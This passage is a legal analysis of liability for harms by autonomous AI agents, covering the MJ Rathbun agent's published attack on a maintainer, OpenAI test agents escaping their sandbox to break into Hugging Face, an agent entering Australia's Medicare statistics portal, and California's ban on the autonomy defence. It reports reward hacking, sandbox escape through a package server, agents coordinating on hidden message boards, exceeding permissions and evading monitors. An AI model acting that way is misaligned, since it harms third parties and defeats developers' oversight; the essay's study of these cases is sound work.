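To classify a harmful step, a court would look in the agent's log for a goal set by a human and a chain of steps linking that goal to the harm. It would also check whether the step was within the agent's permissions and whether the agent should have asked for confirmation. Yao thinks the Rathbun case began as collaborative planning, moved towards drift when the agent wrote the attack, and raised a design problem when the agent published it without review. The operator's liability would depend on how much autonomy they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer might be primarily liable for letting the agent publish without a check.

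The attack probably does not count as drift, even under Yao's own rule. Shaming a maintainer is a way, though a nasty one, to get code accepted, and the operator had also asked for blog posts. *Bushey* and *Bazley* support this reading, since an act can be unwanted and still be part of the job. A frolic also traditionally requires a worker with private purposes, and Huberman argues that machines have none.

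The framework may also give operators less reason to pay attention, because under both the contractor and frolic models, users tend to escape liability for steps they did not control. Yao partly deals with this by counting a user's informed choice of autonomous operation against them, and suggests that this choice may support a defence that the user accepted the risk. That defence would make sense if the man who sent an agent to Davos sued its developer over the cost of the trip, but Shambaugh had not accepted any risk.

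Yao's emphasis on developers is also hard to apply to an agent that its operator assembled from a free program, several companies' models and a home-made instruction file. The operator was arguably both the deployer and the user, and if so would be liable for the missing review step. Yao argues more convincingly that foreseeing a general type of harm may establish a duty of care but does not show how to divide fault among several parties.

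### An animal with a known temper

In *The Accountability Gap*, the blogger Jonas (2026) compares the operator to someone who releases a dog in a crowded park and calls the result a social experiment. The law is more lenient towards dog owners than this comparison suggests. Under an American rule that Mukherjee and Chang cite, the keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable if they know, or have reason to know, that it is abnormally dangerous. Nothing in Shambaugh's account suggests that this agent had attacked anyone before 11 February. The operator would be in a weaker position if they wrote the line about not standing down, because they would then resemble an owner who had trained a dog to be aggressive. The rule would also have fitted easily if the agent had attacked a second maintainer in the six days after 11 February.

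Keepers of wild animals are strictly liable even without any such history. Huberman rejects the comparison with wild animals because autonomous machines are not exceptionally dangerous and some, such as self-driving cars, should be safer than the people they replace. That argument is good for cars, but less obviously so for agents that publish accusations about people.

Many operators may soon have the knowledge that the rule for domestic animals requires. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another agent, which blogged complaints about Wikipedia's editors after they banned it. As such reports accumulate, operators will find it harder to plead ignorance, but the behaviour will also look less abnormal for an agent. A claimant might then do better in negligence, where a common danger counts as foreseeable.

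A keeper learns a dog's temper by living with it. Months of good behaviour may prove little about an agent, because its behaviour can change overnight if it edits its instructions or its operator switches to another model. However, the operator can open a file and read the agent's instructions, while a dog's keeper has nothing similar to check.

### Proving who wrote the instructions

The best evidence would be a dated history of every change to SOUL.md, which Shambaugh had asked to see before the operator came forward. The operator published only one version. The agent's blog included a matching copy, but without the last several lines. If the agent edited the file and followed its instruction to report changes, the operator should also have messages reporting the edits.

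Suppose a court would hold the operator liable for ordering the article or writing the combative lines, but not if the agent added those lines through its own edits. Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted autonomously at 75%. Self-editing would have to explain more than two-thirds of those autonomous cases for the operator to have a better than 50% chance of escaping liability. The published evidence isn't enough to tell whether it does. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logs and failed to keep them, which seems fair when an operator invited an agent to rewrite itself and kept no record of the changes.

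### An operator nobody can name

Nobody can sue a user, an employer or an animal's keeper without first identifying them. Rathbun's operator is still anonymous in Shambaugh's account and did not have to come forward. Shambaugh has found clues to the operator's identity but has not published them because he does not want a witch hunt. A court cannot draw conclusions from missing logs against a person who is not before it.

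Shambaugh calls the agent "untraceable", which may be a little strong. American courts allow claims against unnamed defendants and can order a website to disclose who holds an account, and the companies whose models the operator used may have payment records. But tracing someone this way takes time and money, and an operator who runs an open model on a home computer leaves far fewer records. Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents and tie them to their owners, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce those rules.

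Even if the operator is found, the victim may not be compensated, since a hobbyist may be unable to pay. For such cases Yao suggests compulsory insurance or no-fault funds, which many countries already use to compensate victims of hit-and-run drivers. Insured motorists fund those schemes, but agents like Rathbun have no equivalent group of registered owners to charge.

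## OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare systems: what earlier signs made foreseeable

MJ Rathbun's operator could at least argue that no agent had published an attack like that before. OpenAI had more warning when, in July 2026, agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In late May, some OpenAI employees had seen agents leaving messages for one another on a company server and getting onto the internet, neither of which those agents were supposed to be able to do. Lawyers call such information "notice". A defendant who has had notice of a danger can hardly claim that a reasonable person would not have thought of it, although the parties can often dispute which danger the notice concerned.

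### From a test to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what its models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet, but could fetch software packages through a server inside OpenAI's network. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and used login details that strangers had left exposed online. They had guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

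An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, played a smaller part. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

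| Date in 2026 | What happened or came to light | Who at OpenAI knew | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using the package server as a message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | An internal team | No decision on record |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | Responders and on-call staff | They advised that the run did not need to stop |
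| 4–5 July | The package server failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Responders and their leaders, though the leaders were unaware of the message board | They opened a security incident, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI brought a rebuilt server into use and blocked the known flaw | The security team | Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
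| 8–13 July | Agents got back onto the internet, set up a new message board and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in without naming a culprit | OpenAI, as a customer | It asked whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | The security team | It began stopping ExploitGym runs |
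| 20–21 July | Credentials in the agents' possession matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | The security team, then the public | OpenAI told Hugging Face, blocked the test and disclosed its role |

OpenAI is almost the only source for what its employees knew. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, worked at its offices for a total of six days. But they set out to understand what the agents had done, rather than what the agents' supervisors had decided (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). WIRED reported that OpenAI had not explained why the employees who knew about the message board did not tell its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. Stuckey wrote that his team's theory at the time was "wildly different from what we know now".

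OpenAI also concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post, published the same day, uses "should have" instead. A claimant's lawyer would quote the blog post, because "should have" concerns what was reasonable rather than only what was possible. American courts generally admit a defendant's own statements, although they do not usually let a claimant prove negligence by pointing to improvements the defendant made after an accident.

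### An old habit and a new route

The agents were trying to cheat. AI researchers have known for at least a decade about this behavior, called reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. In a well-known early case that OpenAI described, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

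OpenAI found more serious examples when it reviewed the research model's training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made the model more likely to do such things again. Such attempts became more frequent as training went on. OpenAI did this review only after the break-in, so the findings are evidence of what the company could have discovered by looking earlier, but they are not evidence that it knew.

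Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the ExploitGym test, and its creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. This was a clue, because an agent that has learned not to give up is likely to try illegitimate solutions when a task has no legitimate one. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198, which make up 22% of the test. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved (93% spread over 198 tasks, against 7% spread over 700).

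Nobody could have known the 93% figure beforehand, but OpenAI could have listed the unsolved tasks from its earlier results. It could then have dropped those tasks, given agents less time on them, or monitored agents most closely while they worked on them. Dropping the tasks would have made the test somewhat less useful, because tasks that earlier models could not do help show whether a new model is better. Closer monitoring would have avoided this drawback.

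The agents' method was new. Each was supposed to work alone on its own task, but they pooled their discoveries and divided up the work. OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" in its first announcement, and the company describes it as the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an unauthorised attack. Hugging Face said it had never handled anything like it, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026).

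Even an expert on reward hacking might not have predicted how long the attack would continue. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading program would also check how they had found it. Many went on attacking Hugging Face for days, which had no effect on their scores.

### Which danger OpenAI had notice of

How foreseeable the break-in was depends on how generally a court describes the harm. A suitable description is that agents taking a hacking test may get onto the internet and attack somebody else's system to complete it. Precautions against that, such as stronger isolation and having someone ready to stop the run, would protect outsiders. "Agents will cheat on tests" is too general, because cheating usually only produces a misleading score, and the obvious precaution against that is better grading. The exact series of flaws that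 the agents exploited is too specific, because hardly anyone could have listed them in advance.

OpenAI had thought of at least the first half of that danger. Its technical report lists uncontrolled network activity among the risks the sandbox was meant to address. A developer that builds a sandbox to contain a risk cannot easily say that it did not foresee the risk, so the argument has to be about whether OpenAI should have expected the sandbox to fail. An internal team had seen it fail in late May. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over the server meant to be the sandbox's only controlled opening.

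OpenAI can point out that it fixed the flaw it had found. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had solved the problem. The agents then used a different flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the flaw that OpenAI had just fixed had also been unknown until its agents discovered it. Once they had found one, it was foreseeable that they would find another. Fixing the flaw and clearing the server also left the model unchanged. The agents that set up the second message board used a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the first route to the internet were open, so it had probably learned to look for such routes. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming on 7 July.

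A claimant would also have to show that a reasonable precaution would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI uses software that reads its agents' written reasoning and raises an alarm, and it says the version it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In July it already used such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding, but not on these tests. Extending them to the tests would have been a small burden compared with what was at stake, which is the comparison used in Hand's formula.

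But an alarm prevents harm only if someone acts on it. On 27 June staff received an alarm, traced it to the agents, and let the run continue. OpenAI could hardly use that decision to argue that another warning would have made no difference, since the decision may have been careless. A claimant's simplest argument on factual causation is that OpenAI should have kept the tests switched off after 5 July until it understood what the agents had been doing. That would have stopped this break-in, though it would also have delayed research.

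### Hindsight

Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The jury in any trial over the Hugging Face incident would know the outcome and would see three or four warnings listed together, whereas the staff on duty saw them among everything else that happened in a large research operation. OpenAI later reviewed billions of agent runs. That many runs will include a lot of odd behaviour, most of it harmless, and a company that stopped work for every instance would get little done.

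The fair test of foreseeability is how often alarms like the one in June are followed by serious harm. Finding earlier signs after a break-in doesn't settle this, because most disasters have them. OpenAI has not published how many similar alarms led to nothing, so the decision of 27 June is hard to judge. However, the responders had more to go on than an unexplained alarm, since they had found agents using an unauthorised message board and moving through the network.

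The argument that the warning signs are clear only in hindsight is strongest for late May, when an agent asking others for a missing file might have seemed merely odd. It is much weaker for 5 July, because an administrator-level takeover of a company server by the company's own agents is unusual, and the people who decided to restart the tests knew about it.

Outside experts have said that the incident was predictable. The day after OpenAI disclosed it, Fortune (2026) reported that safety researchers had been warning of such incidents for years. Toner (2026), who once sat on OpenAI's board, titled her piece *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*. Kolochenko, a cybersecurity specialist quoted by ImmuniWeb, thinks that agents doing security tests "almost certainly will" go rogue if the safeguards are inadequate.

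Comments made after the event are weak evidence of what was foreseeable before it. Even an early warning that something will happen eventually does not help an engineer decide whether to stop a particular run. A court should give more weight to warnings from before July that were specific enough about the danger to suggest a precaution.

The Hugging Face incident now gives other developers such a warning. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. On 11 August the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, published advice that lists agents' ability to exploit software flaws among the causes of unsafe or unexpected actions and recommends that a human review and approve what agents do (ASD, 2026). A developer whose agent escapes from a hacking test in December 2026 can no longer call this kind of harm unprecedented,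 even if the agent's method is new.

### Knowledge divided between teams

OpenAI could also argue that nobody there had all the relevant information. The people who ran the security response in July did not know about the message board that a different team had seen in May. Each group may have acted sensibly on what it knew.

This argument would carry little weight in a civil case. American law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, if the information matters to their jobs. Otherwise a large firm could protect itself by keeping its departments from sharing information. The failure to pass on the information may itself be a breach, because a reasonable company that tests hacking agents would make sure that someone who could stop them was told of any odd behaviour. OpenAI has since set rules on who must be told of such behaviour and who may halt a run. If responders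 to a severe alert cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

A court may never decide the matter. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. If his company sued in negligence, it would face the restrictions on recovering purely economic loss, since it spent money on an investigation and repairs but nobody was hurt. OpenAI could also argue that flaws in Hugging Face's own software were partly to blame. But attorneys general from 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve its evidence, and Alabama's, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena on 24 August, according to CyberScoop.

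### The Medicare statistics portal

Another OpenAI agent had broken into a government computer three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody at the company noticed until August. Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, handles data on more than 27 million people, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026), but the agent entered a separate portal that provides researchers with statistics. The dates come from emails and text messages that the government released in November and that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes.

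OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public material. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after the review of past runs, but did not notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. OpenAI emailed the notice to a public inbox for security tips, where staff found it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

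OpenAI's staff did not know of the Medicare breach, so it could not have warned them about Hugging Face. Foreseeability is also harder to establish for the Medicare breach, because that agent was doing ordinary research, whereas the ExploitGym agents had been instructed to hack something and hacked the wrong target. By 19 June, OpenAI's staff had noticed only one of the signs on the company's published timeline, the one from late May. The alarm of 27 June and the server takeover came later, so they are not evidence of what anyone knew or should have known when the agent entered the portal.

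Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September, and much of the argument that followed was about criminal law. He said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

### Offences that require intent

Unlike negligence, most serious crimes require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed for Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), named unauthorised access to restricted data as a relevant offence. He called AI agents "a poor fit" for it because an agent has no legal personality and so cannot itself hold the intent.

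The elements of that offence appear in AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* and in section 478.1 of Australia's *Criminal Code Act 1995*. The nearest American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

| Offence | What the accused must intend or know | What needs less than that |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, section 478.1: unauthorised access to restricted data | Must intend the access and know it is unauthorised | Nothing |
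| Australia, section 477.2: unauthorised changes that impair data | Must know the change is unauthorised | The impairment: recklessness is enough |
| United States, section 1030(a)(2): taking information from a computer | Must intentionally access the computer without authorisation | Obtaining the information: no further intent |
| United States, section 1030(a)(5)(B) and (C): damage through unauthorised access | Must intentionally access the computer without authorisation | The damage: recklessness for the graver offence, no fault for the lesser |

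In all four, a prosecutor must prove that the intrusion itself was intentional, but can sometimes prove less than intent for its consequences. No human at OpenAI appears to have intended an intrusion.

The physical elements of the Australian offence are easier to prove. Under the Code, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and starting the agent probably does. The Code also covers conduct abroad that has results in Australia, though prosecuting a foreign company for conduct that occurred wholly overseas requires the attorney-general's written consent.

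Australian law defines intention a little more widely than ordinary speech does. A person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Suppose a developer plans a billion runs, knowing that one in ten million ends in a break-in (these figures are invented). It can expect about 100 break-ins and be practically certain of at least one. A prosecutor might therefore argue that the developer intends the break-ins.

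Courts would probably resist this argument, because it would also make a murderer of anyone who builds a long tunnel knowing that such projects tend to involve deaths. They might be less reluctant if the developer knew the rate, had a cheap way to reduce it and did nothing. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI knew of any such rate in June. It has since notified dozens of outside organisations about its agents' conduct, so it knows more now and would find a repetition harder to explain. Like the majority's test in *Quoine*, the rule unfortunately favours a firm that never examines its agents' records, because that firm never acquires the guilty knowledge.

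The law has no established way to treat what an AI agent writes as its developer's knowledge. During the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and went on anyway, while others refused to take part. If an employee had written that note, it would be strong evidence against both the employee and the company.

### Fault without a guilty individual

Australia's Code has unusually broad rules on corporate crime, which might seem to offer a way round this. The Legal 500's *White Collar Crime* (2025) explains that the Code applies to companies as it does to individuals. Under Part 2.5 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), a company has the necessary intention or knowledge if it expressly or tacitly authorised or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager. The prosecutor can instead show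 that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law in question, or that the company failed to create a culture that required obeying it.

"Culture" here includes the practices of the part of the company where the activity took place. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI's researchers made a practice of running powerful agents with reduced safeguards and little supervision, and that this led to unauthorised access. The agents' training might support this argument, since it rewarded some of them for getting round restrictions.

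But OpenAI did not want those results and says it patches most such exploits when it finds them. Failing to control agents also falls short of tolerating crime, and the clearest example of tolerance, the advice of 27 June, came eight days after the Medicare breach. Prosecutors have seldom used the culture provisions, so there is little case law on how broadly they apply. Under the Code, if an offence requires intention or knowledge, proving that the directors or a senior manager were merely reckless is not enough.

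The Code would suit OpenAI's situation much better if negligence were an element of the two Australian offences in the table, but it is not. Where negligence is an element, a court may add together the conduct of many employees, none of whom was negligent alone, and may treat a company's poor systems for passing on information as evidence of its negligence. That is close to what went wrong with the message board.

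American prosecutors face a similar obstacle. A corporation is criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, but an employee must normally have had the required intent. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that a bank could be treated as knowing everything its employees separately knew. That rule would help prosecutors combine what different OpenAI employees knew, but it would not establish an intent to enter Hugging Face's systems, which none of the employees seems to have had.

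A prosecutor also cannot rely on what OpenAI's staff intended in the test. A man who shoots at one person and hits another is guilty because the law transfers his intent to the actual victim. The staff intended the agents to break into a target that the company had set up for the test and was entitled to attack, so they had no criminal intent to transfer. The position would be different if an employee had seen agents inside Hugging Face on 11 July and deliberately left them there.

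Victims can also bring civil claims under the American act, but only if someone has violated it, so they face the same problem of intent. The act expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software. California bans the defence that the AI acted autonomously, but only in civil claims, so the ban does not help prosecutors.

### Calls for charges and new laws

Some experts want a prosecution regardless. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that Australia should prosecute OpenAI and hold its officers accountable. He said that disconnecting the computer from the internet would have prevented the hack. Dana McKay of RMIT University thought that letting the hack go unchallenged would set a poor precedent. She also objected to calling the agent "misaligned", because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. Walsh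 and McKay make a reasonable case that OpenAI was careless. Carelessness would matter in a negligence claim, but it does not establish the intent that the computer offences require.

A government taskforce is considering law enforcement and legislation, and Albanese has promised "legal consequences". In September, Services Australia would not say whether it would take the matter to the police. Headlines at the time suggested that the agent might also have entered other government systems. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three were potentially compromised. OpenAI apologised and set up its own Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

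In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the Hugging Face incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, though they had drafted the bill by 13 July, before the incident became public. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. This requirement deals with control more than liability. Developers would also have to report certain events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, but only if they happened outside structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

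Australia plans AI legislation for 2027, which may require companies to report when their agents hack someone by mistake. A reporting duty would address the month OpenAI took to tell Services Australia, and it would put other developers on notice sooner. Parliament could go further and make it an offence for a company's agent to enter a computer without permission, regardless of intent. But the company would still have a defence under section 10.1 of the Criminal Code if the intrusion resulted from a non-human act beyond its control that it could not reasonably have been expected to guard against. A court would have to decide how much control a developer has over an agent it chose to run, and what the developer had already seen its agents do.

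## California's ban on the defence that the AI acted autonomously

Since 1 January 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants in civil cases from pleading that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Australia's Criminal Code leaves some room for a similar argument, in which a company blames a non-human act beyond its control. Defendants in California may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did, which is usually the more serious argument.

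### Who is covered and what they may not argue

Subdivision (a) defines AI as a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual surroundings. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this covered everything from search engines to the most advanced models. B2C2's trading program might fall outside the definition because it followed fixed rules and arguably inferred nothing. That would hardly matter, since a programmer has little basis for claiming that such a program acted autonomously.

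Subdivision (b) applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. The bill originally covered only those who developed or used the AI, according to LegiPlex. Adding "modified" makes it clear that the ban covers a firm that adapts somebody else's model. The ban applies to all civil claims and all kinds of harm, including purely financial loss, but it creates no new right to compensation. It restricts only defendants, so a plaintiff may still tell the jury that an agent acted by itself and argue that the company was careless to let it.

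Subdivision (c) preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", along with other evidence that someone else was at fault. An affirmative defence is one that the defendant must raise and prove. The wording is a little odd because the plaintiff normally has to prove causation in a negligence claim, but it does fit the defence that an unforeseeable intervening act broke the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. A defendant can no longer argue that the AI's autonomous act broke that link, but can still argue that a hacker's or a customer's act did.

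| What a defendant might argue after an agent injures someone | Under section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| The agent did it by itself, so we are not responsible | Barred |
| No reasonable company would have foreseen harm of this kind | Allowed |
| The injury would have happened anyway | Allowed |
| Another company or the victim was partly at fault | Allowed |
| The agent had abandoned the task we gave it | Unclear |

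In May 2025, the privacy committee's staff wondered whether owners of "rogue AI" would claim that it had acted outside its duties. The operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun would want to argue this if a court adopted Huberman's theory of vicarious liability. The plaintiff would reply that this is the barred defence under another name. The operator probably has the stronger argument, because that theory requires the plaintiff to show that the harm fell within the agent's task, and the section does not reduce what plaintiffs have to prove.

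Subdivision (c) allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". Courts will probably not count an AI system as an entity, because defendants could then use this clause to bring back the defence that subdivision (b) removes. Unlike Carro and Lagnado's participants, a California jury therefore could not assign much of the blame to the machine. It would have to find a person or company at fault, or decide that nobody was.

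### A defence that hardly anyone had used

Maggy Krell, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, said that AI had already coaxed children into self-harm and suicide, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the final version passed 38–0 in the Senate and 78–0 in the Assembly. But the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the staff analysis prepared for the final vote, calls the bill "largely preemptive" and the defence legally untested.

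The legislature's main example was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). DLA Piper (2026) mentions a German case, now on appeal, in which the defendant also tried to treat an AI system as a third party.

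Plaintiffs have to spend money to defeat even a hopeless defence. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, which co-sponsored the bill, argued that without the bill some injured people might be bullied out of suing. It added that an AI system has no insurance or bank account. Courts had taken 25 years to decide that ordinary product liability law applied to Amazon's marketplace, and the institute wanted to avoid another delay that long.

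TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected that the bill could impose strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also warned that a judge might exclude any evidence about how the AI had behaved. The Senate committee's staff replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims. Legislators nevertheless added subdivision (c) on 2 September 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). The addition dealt with most of TechNet's objection, because a company that took reasonable care can still win a negligence case.

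The amendment left the legislative record slightly inconsistent. According to the Assembly's final analysis, defendants might argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". The privacy committee had quoted that passage in May, months before the legislature expressly preserved evidence about foreseeability. A plaintiff's lawyer may quote the passage, but a court should prefer the statute's text to an explanation that staff wrote for an earlier version of the bill.

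By early December 2026 no court appears to have published a ruling that applies the section. One may come from the ChatGPT lawsuits covered by the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which concerns a request to coordinate them. In one of these, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT coached 16-year-old Adam Raine to kill himself. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the chatbot had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the product, as Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. Section 1714.46 would allow both arguments because neither depends on the chatbot's autonomy.

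### The postponed heart operation

Without the autonomy defence, a developer's best argument will often be that the harm was unforeseeable. Whether that argument succeeds depends largely on how generally a court describes the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly gives a critically ill cardiac patient a low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The estate sues the developer for negligence.

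The developer would describe the harm as narrowly as possible. It would say that it designed the agent to run a hospital efficiently, and that the error came from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and this hospital's data. The estate would prefer a description broad enough to cover any injury that a malfunctioning agent causes. A hospital administrator might use a description between these two, that a scheduling agent may postpone surgery for someone who urgently needs it.

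| How the court describes the harm | Foreseeable? | Likely ruling | Precaution it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| This agent would give this patient a low priority because of how its planning interacted with the hospital's data | No | Some judges would dismiss the claim before trial | None |
| A scheduling agent may postpone a patient who urgently needs surgery | Yes | The case goes to a jury, which decides whether the developer took reasonable care | Human approval before the agent postpones an urgent case |
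| An AI agent may cause physical injury through malfunction | Almost always | The developer owed a duty, but the jury still has to decide what care required | Testing, in general |

The middle description is the most useful for deciding whether the developer was careless, because it suggests a precaution that would have worked. The UK taskforce's July 2026 statement uses a test of similar breadth, which refers to "acts of the kind in question".

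Even if the estate won on foreseeability, it would still have to show that the patient would probably have survived if the hospital had operated on time. The developer could also argue that the hospital had entered the wrong urgency code or switched off an alert, because section 1714.46 allows evidence of other people's fault.

The judge decides duty, so a narrow description can end a case early at that stage. American courts have argued about whether foreseeability belongs to duty or to proximate cause since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). In that case, a railway guard made a passenger's package of fireworks fall and explode, injuring a woman some distance away. The majority held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. The dissenting judge would have treated foreseeability as part of proximate cause, which the jury decides.

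Jonathan Cardi, whose 2011 survey Abungu relies on, found that most state courts still consider foreseeability when deciding duty and look closely at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Only a handful consistently consider a general category of harm instead. Kentucky moved towards the category approach because its judges had been dismissing too many cases before trial.

California is one of the easier states for the estate. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), its Supreme Court told judges deciding duty to consider foreseeability at a fairly general level and leave the details of the accident to the jury. A California judge would therefore probably accept the second or third description, and the developer would have to save the first for arguing legal causation. Abungu gives New York as an example of a state that examines the facts closely at the duty stage, so the developer would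 have a better chance of avoiding a trial there.

Juries deciding breach look at the risk the defendant created, not at the exact injury. Cardi gives the example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent. By the same reasoning, two developers whose identical agents each postponed a heart operation were equally careless, even if one patient was harmed and the other happened to recover, though the developer whose agent caused the harm will owe far more in damages.

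### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, objects to courts excusing developers when an unpredictable agent does something unexpected, because the developers chose to make it unpredictable. He starts from an account of abstraction by Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar. An engineer who designs a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. Every design leaves something out, and deciding what to leave out is part of the engineer's job.

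AI developers make similar decisions. They use large neural networks because these are more accurate than decision trees or written rules, even though they are harder to understand. In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward and let the system find its own way to earn it, because they cannot write instructions for every situation. Abungu concludes that an agent's opacity and autonomy result from decisions developers made largely for performance and profit. Developers should not be able to escape liability by pointing to unpredictability they built in.

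Abungu treats the transfer of control from programmer to machine as something the developer did and can be held responsible for. Matthias described the same transfer but thought it left nobody responsible. Abungu's account fits an ordinary commercial product better, because its maker can decide not to release it or can limit what it does.

Abungu considers three objections. The first is that complex systems are inherently unpredictable, whatever the developer intends. He replies that developers could make them less unpredictable by choosing differently, and that ignoring known risks is itself a choice. The second is that AI companies spend heavily on making their models easier to interpret. He regards this as an attempt to repair a problem they created by putting performance first. The third is that the whole industry builds AI this way. He replies that courts have long held that a common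 practice can still be careless, which was also the weakness in Tesla's argument that other carmakers lacked geofences too.

His reply to the first objection is only partly convincing. A hospital could use written rules to schedule operations, so the developer of a scheduling agent had a more predictable alternative. But nobody can use decision trees to build an agent that researches any topic or repairs any software. In practice, the developer of such an agent can only release it, restrict it or not build it. The argument also applies equally to every developer of neural networks, so it cannot help a jury tell careful developers from careless ones.

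The argument does show that developers have some foresight. A company that uses reinforcement learning because the system will find methods nobody thought of should expect it to do so. The company also knows that the system will make kinds of errors the company has not listed. This is a good reason to describe the harm in general terms when deciding whether the company owed a duty, but it does not establish which precautions the company should have taken.

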